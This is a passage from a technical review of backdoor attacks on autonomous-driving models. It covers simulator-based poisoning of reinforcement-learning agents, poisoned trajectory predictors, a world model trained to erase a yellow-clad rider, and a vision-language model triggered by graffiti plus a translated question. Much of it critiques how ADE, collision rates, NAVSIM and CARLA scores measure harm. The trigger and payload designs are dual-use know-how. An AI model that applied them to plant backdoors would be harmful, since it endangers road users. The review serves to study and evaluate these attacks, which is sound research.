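All three methods need access to the rewards, which the victim's own software often calculates. The malicious simulator in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* therefore needs another way to discourage the agent from ignoring the trigger. In this attack, which Rathbun and colleagues call Daze, the simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same scene without the trigger. If the agent does anything else, the simulator carries out random actions instead of the agent's commands for several steps.

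Random actions are bad for almost any task, so the victim's own reward calculation penalizes the actions that lead to them. Suppose a scene is worth 50 to an agent in control of the car, but only 35 if some random steering comes first. The target action is then better by about 15, and the attacker doesn't need to know either number.

The guarantee resembles the earlier ones. Any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the target action when triggered, and is also optimal in the untampered simulator. This assumes that acting at random is never part of the best strategy. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the assumption can fail in some states without harming the attack, as long as the agent may later reach a state where random actions hurt its performance.

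On three simulated robots with continuous controls, Daze succeeded between 92.4% and 98.5% of the time when it poisoned 1% of the steps. An attack counted as successful if every component of the action came within 0.2 of the target. The group also trained policies for two physical robots in simulators built to match the real rooms closely. The attack succeeded 92.3% and 93.2% of the time on these policies, also measured in simulation.

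They then moved the poisoned policies onto two real robots, which used depth cameras. One was a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. With the trigger present, it accelerated, hardly turned and crashed. The other, a Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table, responded to the trigger by turning sharply left, crashing and dropping the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe these were the first backdoors in reinforcement learning to cause harmful behaviour on real robots. For the Turtlebot, they compare the speeds recorded in one run with the trigger and one without. The large difference shows that a backdoor planted entirely in simulation can still work on hardware, but two runs are too few to show how often it does.

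### Raising the safety cost

In safety-constrained reinforcement learning, the policy must maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behavior, such as time spent in hazardous areas, below a limit. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) plant a backdoor that makes the policy exceed this limit without reducing its reward.

The attacker first trains a safe policy that stays within the limit and an unsafe one that only maximizes reward. The backdoored policy is then trained to act more like the safe policy and less like the unsafe one in ordinary scenes, and to do the reverse when the trigger, a particular arrangement of five vases on the floor, is present. Guo and colleagues define the properties that the finished policy should have, but unlike the Northeastern group, they don't prove that an optimal policy must have them.

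They do report enough to run the four-condition test on a measure closer to harm than the policy's choice of action. In one task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. The unpoisoned cautious policy had an average cost of 26.2 with the vases placed at random and 26.3 with the trigger arrangement. For one backdoored policy, the averages were 22.6 and 45.9. The backdoor added about 23 points of cost, although individual episodes varied widely. The trigger also raised the backdoored policy's reward from 15.9 to 21.7, so an operator who watched only the reward would have thought the robot was doing better.

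Guo and colleagues tested 45 combinations of robot, safety method and poisoning frequency, and 40 met their standards for both effect and concealment. All five failures came at the two lowest poisoning frequencies.

### From an optimal policy to a crash

The proofs for SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze describe optimal policies, but real training may produce a policy that is far from optimal. Q-Incept's guarantee covers Highway Merge like any other task, yet the trained agents took the target action in well under two thirds of triggered cases at the highest poisoning rate tested. Provable defences against backdoors also depend on idealised assumptions.

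The trigger in these proofs is also a mathematical operation that turns an ordinary observation into a triggered one perfectly every time. Some of the experiments come close to this, such as the bitcoin task, where the trigger was an extra yes-or-no input that was always "no" in ordinary data. But a camera image of a poster in the rain may be neither an ordinary observation nor a triggered one, and the theorems don't specify what the policy does then. They therefore don't show whether the real trigger works or how often a lookalike sets it off.

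The proofs also do not establish that the target action does any damage. SleeperNets is designed to remove future consequences from the agent's calculation, so its theorem holds equally for a swerve into a wall and a swerve on an empty road. In the bitcoin task, the SleeperNets trigger made the agent bet everything on a fall in the price 100% of the time. But Rathbun and colleagues note that the agent could reverse the bet the next day, which limited the loss to one day's price change. A car that accelerates for a single step may likewise have time to brake. Finding out requires either letting the triggered policy drive or modeling how the vehicle moves, as *BADControl* does for a conventional controller, using frequency-response analysis.

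## Tests on recorded driving data

Many researchers test driving models on recordings of human driving, which requires neither a car nor a simulator. Most of the studies below use the nuScenes dataset. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 1,000 20-second scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore by vehicles with cameras and laser scanners.

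### From camera frames to a score

The tester runs the planner on one recorded moment at a time. The planner receives the images from the car's six cameras, often with the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left". It returns six waypoints, one for each half second of the next three seconds. The tester then measures how far each waypoint is from where the human driver was at that time. The test is open-loop, so the next recorded images are the same even if the planner's waypoints lead into a wall.

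Two scores summarise the distances. The average displacement error (ADE) is their mean, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the last one:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $p_t$ is the human driver's position and $T$ is the number of steps.

Suppose a planned path has one waypoint per second, for simplicity, and is off by 0.5 m after one second, 1.0 m after two and 3.0 m after three. Some researchers, including the developers of the planner UniAD, report the error at each moment, which is 3.0 m at three seconds. Others, including the developers of the planner VAD, report the mean of all the errors up to that moment, which is 1.5 m at three seconds.

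| Time | Error at that moment | Mean error up to that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 1.0 m | 0.75 m |
| 3 s | 3.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Average of the three rows | 1.5 m | 0.92 m |

The "3-second error" of this path is therefore either 3.0 m or 1.5 m, depending on the convention. A reader who compares two papers without checking which convention each uses could wrongly conclude that one planner is twice as accurate as the other, or that an attack did half as much damage.

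Neither convention accounts for the direction of an error. A backdoor that makes a car stop in its own lane, 1.5 m short of where the human driver was, would produce the same 1.5 m error as one that puts the car 1.5 m to the side, partly in the path of oncoming traffic.

### What counts as a collision

To tell these cases apart, researchers also report a collision rate. The tester draws a box the size of the car around each planned waypoint and checks it against the boxes of the other road users at the same moment. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, define a collision by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Any value above zero counts. Over $N$ planned paths, the rate is

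$$\text{collision rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{IoU}(\hat B_{n,t},\,B^{\,i}_{n,t})>0\ \text{for some } t \text{ and } i\,\big]$$

where $\hat B_{n,t}$ is the planned car's box in path $n$ at step $t$ and $B^{\,i}_{n,t}$ is the box of road user $i$.

A stricter rule would count any path that comes within a set distance of another road user, such as 1 m. The choice of rule changes the result for the car that drifts 1.5 m towards oncoming traffic. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, take urban lanes to be about 3.7 m wide and cars 1.7 m. Two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes would pass 2 m apart. The drift reduces that gap to 0.5 m, which is a violation under a 1 m rule but not a collision under box overlap.

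Messaoud and colleagues assume a minimum lane width of 2.8 m and a car width of 1.77 m, which leaves 1.03 m between cars centred in adjacent lanes. In lanes this narrow, the same drift makes the cars overlap. But a driver only 4 cm off centre also breaks the 1 m rule, so on narrow streets the rule would count a lot of ordinary driving as violations.

Reported rates can differ widely depending on whether a test counts only planned paths that overlap another object's box or also those that pass within a metre of one. If 3 of 1,000 paths overlap a box and 20 more pass within a metre, the rate is 0.3% under the first rule and 2.3% under the second.

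Checking for box overlap can also miss a crash completely. If two 4.5 m cars drive toward each other, each at 50 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by about 14 m in half a second. Their boxes overlap for only about a third of a second as they pass through each other, so a test that checks every half second would miss roughly one head-on collision in three.

The opposite mistake occurs when the planned car drives more slowly than the human driver did. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and may drive through the planned car's box, although a real driver would probably have braked. Xiong and colleagues also point out that the amount of overlap doesn't reflect how serious an accident would be, because it leaves out speed.

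Collisions are rare in these tests even without an attack. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four planners on ordinary nuScenes scenes and found average collision rates between 0.10% and 0.29%. The standard validation set has 6,019 frames, so a rate of 0.1% is about six frames.

Xu and colleagues then generated videos in which one nearby vehicle cuts in, tailgates or blocks the lane. They kept only scenes that the car could get through safely by following the human driver's original path. The four planners' collision rates rose to between 1.0% and 7.1%, with VAD's rising from 0.26% to 7.05%. None of these planners had a backdoor, so the clean-model runs in the four-condition test are especially important when the trigger is another car's manoeuvre.

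### Good scores without a camera

A low displacement error on nuScenes can be weak evidence that a planner drives well. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network whose only inputs were the car's own recent path, speed and acceleration, and a route command. It received no camera or laser data, but its error was as low as that of much larger planners that used the cameras.

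Most paths in nuScenes are straight, as Messaoud and colleagues note, and over three seconds a car mostly continues what it was already doing. A rule that extends the car's current motion can therefore have low error on these recordings, even though it would drive into a pedestrian in the car's path. If the human driver keeps a steady speed on a straight road, the rule has no error. If the driver slows gently, at half a metre per second squared, the rule is only 2.25 m off after three seconds.

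*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) found that larger planners also relied mainly on the car's own speed when they received it. The paper proposed also measuring whether the planned path stays on the road.

Since then, many researchers have added closed-loop tests, because a planner with a good open-loop score may still drive badly. Xiong and colleagues, for example, report results on both nuScenes and NeuroNCAP, a simulator that moves the car along its planned path and generates new camera images from its new position. But researchers still use nuScenes to test planners and study backdoors.

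If a planner can score well without using its cameras, a nearly unchanged ADE on clean data is poor evidence that its perception still works after poisoning. Researchers often rely on this evidence to show that a backdoor attack is hard to notice. Failed attacks are also hard to interpret, because a planner that makes little use of its cameras might ignore a visual trigger for the same reason that it would ignore a pedestrian.

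### Backdoors in trajectory prediction

Two of the earlier studies attack trajectory prediction, the part of a driving system that estimates where other road users will go. ADE and FDE work the same way here, but compare another vehicle's predicted path with its actual path. On nuScenes, the model receives two seconds of movement and predicts the next six.

Messaoud and colleagues poisoned a model called Autobot. In their most practical attack, the attacker's car brakes behind the target vehicle, and the model then predicts that the target vehicle will brake or turn right. A car behind should have little influence on the vehicle in front, so this response is good evidence that the model has learned an artificial rule.

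A trigger that combined a car's position with braking worked at a poisoning rate of 5%, and Messaoud and colleagues put the rise in ADE on clean data at less than a metre. Either one alone was harder for the model to learn. When the trigger was only a car's position, 25 m ahead of or behind the target, the model learned it poorly at a poisoning rate of 10%. At 30% it did better, but its ADE on clean data rose from 3.5 m to 3.9 m. The researchers think this is because ordinary traffic often has a car in that position, so the backdoor was probably activating by accident. Braking at any position was harder still to learn, and at 30% poisoning the ADE on clean data rose above 5 m.

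When the payload was a false prediction of braking, this combined trigger raised the average distance between the predicted and true paths from 3.5 m to 6.7 m, and the final error from about 8 m to 16.4 m. When the payload was a false prediction of a right turn, the average distance rose to 4.6 m and the final error to 11.7 m.

These numbers show that the trigger changes the prediction, but they don't reliably indicate how dangerous the change is. A self-driving car that wrongly expects the vehicle ahead to brake may slow down for no reason. If it wrongly expects that vehicle to turn off the road, it may accelerate towards it. The false turn could easily be more dangerous, even though its ADE is about 2 m lower. Messaoud and colleagues didn't connect the model to a planner, so their experiment can't show how a car would respond to either prediction.

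A further problem comes from models that predict several possible paths. Researchers usually score only the closest one, because a reasonable guess that didn't come true shouldn't count against the model:

$$\text{minADE}_k=\min_{j=1,\dots,k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p^{\,(j)}_t-p_t\rVert$$

Suppose a poisoned model predicts five paths for a neighbouring car. One is exactly right, and the other four cut across the self-driving car's lane. The minADE, which scores only the closest path, is zero, yet a cautious planner that considers all five would brake hard. Messaoud and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could go undetected this way, though they left a detailed test for later. The 2024 conference version of their paper, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, proposes judging attacks by the miss rate, which counts a failure when none of the predicted end points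 is close to the true one. This gives a clear yes or no, but one accurate end point out of five is still enough to avoid a miss.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues use a different payload, in which the model mispredicts the path of the vehicle nearest the self-driving car. The trigger is a slightly unusual movement by that same vehicle. They also bend the road layout in the poisoned training samples so that the false path seems to follow the lane. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model and prepares the samples with another model.

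They count an attack as successful when the trigger makes the poisoned model's error at least 1 m larger than the clean model's error on the same sample. This is better than most definitions of success because it removes the trigger's effect on a clean model. They also report the share of clean samples on which the poisoning adds less than 0.5 m of error. With 5% of the data poisoned, the results for the two nuScenes models were:

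| Victim model | ADE, clean model | ADE, poisoned model | ADE, poisoned model with trigger | Success by ADE | Success by FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | 1.22 m | 1.47 m | 2.98 m | 77.0% | 93.1% |
| PGP | 0.94 m | 1.06 m | 2.67 m | 74.2% | 83.5% |

The last two columns describe the same attack on the same model. Errors tend to grow along a path, so the error at the final point is more likely to exceed a 1 m threshold than the average error is. For LaPred, the choice between these two measures alone changes the success rate by 16 percentage points.

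The threshold comes from lane geometry. A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m to spare on each side. But ADE also includes errors along the road, so a prediction that puts a car slightly more than a metre too far forward in its own lane counts as a successful attack. In the 2.8 m lanes that Messaoud and colleagues assume, the same car would leave its lane after moving about half a metre sideways.

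A supplement to *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* tests other thresholds on a second dataset, Argoverse. The success rate falls from 95.3% at 1 m to 89.2% at 2 m, so most of the attacks that exceeded 1 m also exceeded 2 m. However, the main paper gives 95.3% as this model's score on clean data and 91.1% as the attack's success rate, while the supplement reverses the two figures.

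Two tables in the main paper list the same 16 success rates, identical to the second decimal place, for different experiments. Both cover four models, but one varies the number of attacking vehicles from one to four, and the other varies the poisoning rate (5%, 10%, 20% and 50%). Four of the figures should match, because both tables include the experiment with one vehicle at 5%. The other 12 matches are probably a printing error, and until someone corrects it, neither table's trend is reliable.

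### BadDreamer and the missing rider

A more recent attack, described in *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), targets a video world model, a network that predicts the next camera frames from the last few. In the tested system, a separate action module uses the world model's internal representation of the future to choose waypoints. The attacker poisons only the video data and leaves the recorded driving paths unchanged.

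Each training window has eight frames from the front camera. The world model receives four of them and learns to predict the other four. In a poisoned window, Shuai and colleagues insert an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the four input frames but leave the four target frames, which show no rider, unchanged. The world model therefore learns to predict that the rider will disappear a moment later.

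They then freeze the world model and train the action module on clean driving data. If the attack works, the action module still receives a representation of an empty road and drives on.

Shuai and colleagues measure three things. The attack succeeds on the world model if the rider is missing from all four predicted frames. It succeeds at the action stage if the car ought to slow, yield, brake or stop but the module chooses to go, which they call "unsafe go". The joint rate counts windows where both happen. These are the results when the rider appears in all four input frames:

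| World model | Rider missing from prediction | Unsafe go | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% of windows poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% of windows poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The top row shows that the clean system also loses the rider and drives on in one window out of eight, so the backdoor at 5% poisoning adds about 74 percentage points to the joint rate. When the test includes windows where the rider appears in only some input frames, the joint rate is 64.8%, compared with 5.7% for the clean system.

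The study doesn't report how many triggered windows these percentages are based on. An appendix lists 28 validation windows for the 5% attack, but 92.5% of 28 is not a whole number. Eight of the nine figures in the table are consistent with a set of 80 windows. If the set had 80 windows, the 95% interval around 86.2% is roughly 77% to 92%, which is wide but still far above the clean system's figure.

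The large effect seems real, but the explanation is less certain. Shuai and colleagues argue that the car drives on because the rider has vanished from the predicted future. With 2.5% poisoning, however, the rider stayed in at least one predicted frame in 13.8% of windows, and the car drove on in all of them (83.8% unsafe go overall, minus the 70.0% in which the rider had also vanished). The clean system drove on in only about 6% of such cases. Perhaps the rider had disappeared from the other predicted frames, or the poisoning had damaged the internal representation in ways the predicted images don't show. Either way, checking the predicted video for a missing rider would not have caught these cases.

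"Unsafe go" also sounds more like a crash than it is. Shuai and colleagues count one when, in a window where the car should yield, the planned path continues forward and ends at a forward coordinate of at least 1.0. If the unit is metres, this threshold is very low. A car that brakes hard from 50 km/h still travels about 14 m before it stops. Swerving around the rider, as the clean system does in the study's illustration, would also take the car more than a metre forward. The rule probably works best for cars that are already moving slowly.

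The caption to that illustration describes the poisoned system's straight path as ending in a collision, but Shuai and colleagues state that they did not measure closed-loop collisions. They could hardly have used the box-overlap test either, because the rider exists only as pixels in an edited image and has no box in nuScenes. ADE would also be misleading. The human driver saw an empty road and drove straight on, so a planner that avoided the rider would have a larger error than one that hit the rider.

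A real car would receive new images as it approached the rider. BadDreamer might erase the rider from each new prediction, and the car would never brake. Or the rider might appear too large and close to erase, and the car would brake late. The experiment ends with one set of waypoints, so it can't show which would happen.

The false activation rates are more worrying for an ordinary owner. A rider in blue produced the joint failure in 24.6% of windows, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. The real trigger, a rider in the attacker's yellow outfit, produced it in 86.2%, and in that sense the backdoor depends on the specific rider, as Shuai and colleagues conclude. But if a car met 20 other riders for every one in that outfit, and they had the same effect as the rider in blue, they would cause about five failures for each encounter with the real trigger.

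The evidence that the poisoned system works normally without the trigger is also hard to interpret. Its minADE on clean data, over ten sampled paths, was 33.8, compared with 37.2 for the unpoisoned system. The results give no unit, and both systems would be useless if the errors were in metres but very good if they were in centimetres. The poisoned system also predicted images closer to real ones than the unpoisoned system did. Poisoning shouldn't improve a model, so the two systems may have differed in some other way, or training runs may vary by this much.

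### Backdoors in driving question answering

Some driving systems use a vision-language model, which answers written questions about camera images, such as "Is it safe to turn?" Researchers also test these models on recorded images, but the output is text, so there is no path to compare with a human driver's.

The reflection attack by Liu and colleagues makes a model begin its answer with a long irrelevant passage. Its success depends heavily on the share of training images that are poisoned. With a bicycle reflection, the passage appeared in 2.9% of triggered cases at 5% poisoning and in 70.9% at 20%. Liu and colleagues tested two different passages and reported identical rates for both at 5%, 15% and 20% poisoning, but rates of 24.0% and 42.9% at 10%. The identical figures may come from one set of runs.

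Liu and colleagues measure delay by the number of words in a model's answer. With a motorbike reflection as the trigger, one model's average answer grew from 176.7 words to 228.8. The extra passage appeared in only 28% of those answers. If the others kept their normal length, the affected answers grew by about 186 words, roughly doubling in length.

Generating 186 words would take about 6 seconds at 30 words per second, though the speed depends on the hardware. The model's normal answer would take almost as long, so a car that waited for it before braking would be dangerous even without an attack.

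Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combine two triggers. They use an image generator to add graffiti to walls in the camera images, and they translate the question from English into another language, for example Chinese. When both triggers are present, the model inserts the attacker's content into an otherwise plausible answer. They tested poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The average success rate was 86.7% on the smaller version of DriveVLM and 90.0% on the larger one. The false positive rates (how often the attacker's content appears when it shouldn't) were 0.19% and 0%, respectively.

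Those low rates would help an attacker stay hidden, but both triggers could still occur together in ordinary traffic. Graffiti is common in cities, and Wang and colleagues vary its style and position, so the model may respond to graffiti in general. A passenger who asks a question in Chinese near graffiti might then activate the backdoor by accident. A stranger would find it difficult to activate it deliberately if the car's own software writes the questions.

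Wang and colleagues also report that the poisoned model did better on clean questions, by 5.49 points on BLEU-1. They argue that this makes the backdoor very hard to notice through normal performance checks. BLEU-1 measures the share of an answer's words that also appear in a reference answer, with a penalty for answers that are too short. If the reference is "the road is clear", the answer "the road is not clear" scores 80%, because four of its five words match. A model could therefore gain five points on this measure and still give worse advice about whether to brake.

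## How driving simulators score harm

When a planner swerves in a test on recorded data, the recording continues as if the car had stayed on the human driver's path. A simulator can carry out the swerve and calculate what happens next. Simulators differ in how much of the aftermath they calculate, and researchers designed most of the scores to compare driving models, not to measure injuries.

### What each simulator does with an action

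CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders artificial towns and produces the camera images and laser scans a car there would receive. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on the cameras of unpoisoned driving models, ran CARLA in steps of 0.05 seconds. At each step the simulator waits for the model's command, moves the car and the traffic, and produces the next images. The other vehicles can react, so a car behind the attacked car may brake when it does.

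*MetaDrive* (2021) describes a simpler simulator for reinforcement learning that can generate roads and traffic or replay traffic recorded on real roads. The simulator also runs in a closed loop, but vehicles that follow a recording can't react to the victim. A reinforcement-learning task returns a reward at every step, and a researcher measuring harm has to decide what else to count, such as crashes or arrivals.

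NAVSIM falls between a recording and a full simulator. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the driving model receives real camera images once, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and plans the next four seconds. A controller then steers a simplified car along that plan on a map seen from above, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no new images during those four seconds and can't revise its plan.

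A backdoor test in NAVSIM would need the trigger to be in view when the scene starts. If the payload begins only when the car is 10 m from a roadside board, and the scene starts 40 m away, the test would miss the payload. The second version of NAVSIM partly fixes this. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that this version adds artificial follow-up images, prepared in advance, from which the model plans again. Follow-up scenes count more towards the score the closer they are to where the first plan ended. A tester would have to add the trigger to the follow-up images too.

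NAVSIM's main result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model. For each scene it is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The no at-fault collisions score (NC) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Drivable area compliance (DAC) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Ego progress (EP) is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. The time-to-collision score (TTC) is 0 if the car comes too close in time to a collision, and the comfort score (C) is 0 if the ride is too rough.

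Suppose a trigger makes a car stay put when the light turns green. The car makes no progress but breaks no other rule, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 58%. If the trigger instead makes the car hit a pedestrian or roll onto an empty verge, it scores 0 in both cases.

NAVSIM doesn't count some collisions that aren't the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is standing still. This is fair to an ordinary planner, because a car behind it follows a recorded path and can't brake in response. But if a backdoor makes the car stop suddenly, a crash from behind is one of the main dangers, and NAVSIM may not count it.

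NAVSIM makes it harder for a driving model to score well without using sensor data, because its developers removed scenes in which a car could do well by keeping its speed and direction. Driving this way scored 79% on the original data and 22% on the remaining scenes, where human drivers scored 95%.

### The driving score

CARLA's standard score starts with the percentage of the route that the car completes and multiplies it by a penalty for every infraction:

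$$\text{DS}=\text{RC}\times\prod_{j} p_j$$

Here RC is route completion and $p_j$ is the penalty for infraction $j$. In the version Sahu and colleagues used, the penalties are 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

Suppose one trigger makes a car hit a pedestrian after 95% of its route, where the run ends. The driving score is 95 × 0.50 = 47.5. Another trigger makes the car stop for good at 40% without an infraction, which scores 40, so the run that injured a pedestrian gets the better score. A car that finishes its route but runs three red lights on empty streets scores 100 × 0.70³ = 34.3, lower than either.

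The penalty also doesn't depend on speed. A car that touches a pedestrian at 5 km/h and one that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h both lose half their score, although the second has 100 times the kinetic energy.

Two very different runs in Sahu and colleagues' results have nearly the same score, so the scores alone would make the two attacks look equally bad. Both runs used a driving model called Transfuser on a 1,130 m route. Under continuous, severe electromagnetic interference with its cameras, the car got stuck after about 3 m with no infraction and scored 0.26 out of 100. Under continuous blurring, it drove more than 700 m and scored 0.13. Its combined penalty in that run was 0.0019, about what 12 collisions with other vehicles would produce.

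An attack that stops a poor driver can even raise its driving score. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) note in *PlanT 2.0* that the score can fall as a car completes more of its route, if it keeps committing infractions at the same rate. For example, a car that hits another vehicle in every tenth of its route finishes with ten collisions and a score of 0.6. If a trigger stops it after 20% of the route, it has had only two collisions and scores 7.2, twelve times as much. This matters most on long routes, for which Gerstenecker and colleagues use a normalized score that avoids the problem.

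### Bench2Drive's four results

Bench2Drive is a set of standard tests run in CARLA. It has 220 routes of about 150 m, five for each of 44 traffic situations. According to *iPad* (2025), which describes a driving model tested on these routes, each route contains a safety-critical event, and the routes are grouped by skill, such as merging or emergency braking.

Researchers usually report four results. The driving score is averaged over the routes. The success rate, as *DriveDPO* (2025) defines it, is the share of routes on which the car arrives in time without a traffic violation, so a route with a scraped barrier and a route with an injured pedestrian each count as one failure. Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of the traffic around it, and comfort is the share of the drive that is smooth enough.

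The driving score depends on which of two protocols the researcher follows. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CARLA v2 protocol multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. The Bench2Drive protocol counts slow driving only in the efficiency result and allows more time. One model, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under CARLA v2 and 73.86 under Bench2Drive.

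For some payloads, the gap between the CARLA v2 and Bench2Drive scores would be much larger. Suppose a trigger makes a car drive too slowly, and the car finishes its route with two slow-driving infractions and no others. It would score 100 × 0.70² = 49 under the CARLA v2 protocol and 100 under the Bench2Drive protocol. An attacker could choose CARLA v2 to make the attack look powerful, and a developer could choose Bench2Drive to make the car look safe.

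A model's efficiency score can rise while its driving score falls. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested the same trained model at two settings. When it chose the fastest speed it rated as safe instead of the middle one, its efficiency rose from 176 to 253, but its driving score fell from 74.3 to 69.5. A backdoor payload that makes a car drive too fast could therefore raise its efficiency score.

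### The audit of Bench2Drive

The comfort result has a more basic problem, which is that models that stand still longer tend to get higher comfort scores. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) ran eight driving models on all 220 routes and compared each model's comfort score with the share of time it stood still. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The two models that stood still most, UniAD and VAD, had the highest comfort scores and the lowest driving scores.

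Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) all stay within limits. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several errors in the calculation. It is set up for 10 measurements a second, but CARLA supplies 20, which doubles the calculated jerk. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflates the rates about 57 times. As a result, a moving car almost always fails, while a stationary car gains a comfortable segment every second.

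If a car fails every comfort check during 20 seconds of driving, and a trigger then makes it stand still in the road for 20 seconds, its comfort score rises from 0% to 50% because the stationary car passes the checks. A reader might mistake the attack for an improvement.

Correcting the calculation reduced the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal stretches of road instead of into seconds, and the correlation fell to 0.06. The second drop mostly confirms that the change worked as designed, since a stationary car no longer collects any segments. Faster models now tend to score lower (a correlation of −0.69 with efficiency), which is better evidence that the new score measures comfort, though eight models are too few to be sure.

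The corrected score still can't show that a car has stopped for no reason, because it doesn't change while the car is stopped. It would register only the rough braking before the stop.

The audit also found, more importantly for backdoors, that Bench2Drive's default controller can discard the model's steering and aim at a point on the planned route instead. It does this when that point requires a smaller steering angle than the model's own path, or when the car is far off course. In some scenarios, it overrode the model in more than half of the frames.

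A payload that makes the model swerve produces the large steering angles that the controller discards. The simulated car might stay on its route, and a researcher would record a failed attack even though the poisoned model had commanded a swerve. The same model might steer a vehicle with a different controller off the road.

The override affects some models more than others. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched it off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. A dummy driver that used no sensors, kept to 5 m/s and steered towards the route scored 48.6 on the same routes. A model's score can thus depend heavily on the controller, and a visual trigger would not affect that part of the driving. The override applies only to models that pass their waypoints to the default controller, as two of the eight did.

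### Whether NAVSIM predicts Bench2Drive

NAVSIM takes far less computation to run than CARLA, so its score would be useful if it predicted how well a model drives in a closed loop. NAVSIM's developers tested this in another simulator, nuPlan, and found that their score matched closed-loop results better than displacement errors did. But in most of that test, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, as they do in NAVSIM.

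Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive using only published results. These covered 15 driving models, eight of which had complete scores on both tests. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

| NAVSIM result | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
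| Whole PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area (DAC) | 0.71 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0.45 |

Across seven models with published displacement errors, the correlation between error and driving score was −0.36. If displacement error predicted driving score perfectly, the correlation would be −1, because smaller errors should go with better driving. With only seven models, −0.36 could easily be chance.

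The 0.90 is also uncertain, because with eight models a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The models differ in their sensors, size and training data, and most of the Bench2Drive scores came from single runs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues say the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. It scored best of the eight models on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang, Jiang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. This explanation doesn't fit their data very well, because the Bench2Drive protocol they used doesn't deduct points from the driving score for slow driving, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the models that overtook it in the Bench2Drive ranking. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 also swapped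 first and second place.

They also found that multiplying just NC, DAC and EP ranked the models as well as the whole PDM score did. But they worked from published averages, and according to *S2Planner* (2026), averages can't reproduce the official score, which NAVSIM calculates scene by scene. Suppose a car makes full progress but crashes in one scene, and stays safe but makes no progress in another. Multiplying NC by EP in each scene gives 0 both times, while multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

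NC may be more useful for measuring backdoors than its low correlation suggests. The eight models' NC scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, so there was little difference to rank. A triggered model might score 40, in which case NC could be the most informative result. The study shows that NAVSIM can roughly rank working models. It doesn't show that a trigger that lowers a model's NAVSIM score would cause a matching drop in Bench2Drive, where the model has many chances to recover or make things worse.

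### Which measure registers which payload

A total score can hide which kinds of failure occurred, so some researchers report each measure separately. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), another set of tests in CARLA, used ten measures, including collision rate, distance driven off the road, deviation from the route and lane crossings. The driving model with the lowest collision rate, 60%, also ran red lights most often. This may be partly because it completed more of its routes and so passed more lights than models that crashed early. A payload that stops the car could also appear to reduce red-light violations, so counting them per kilometre is less misleading than counting them per run.

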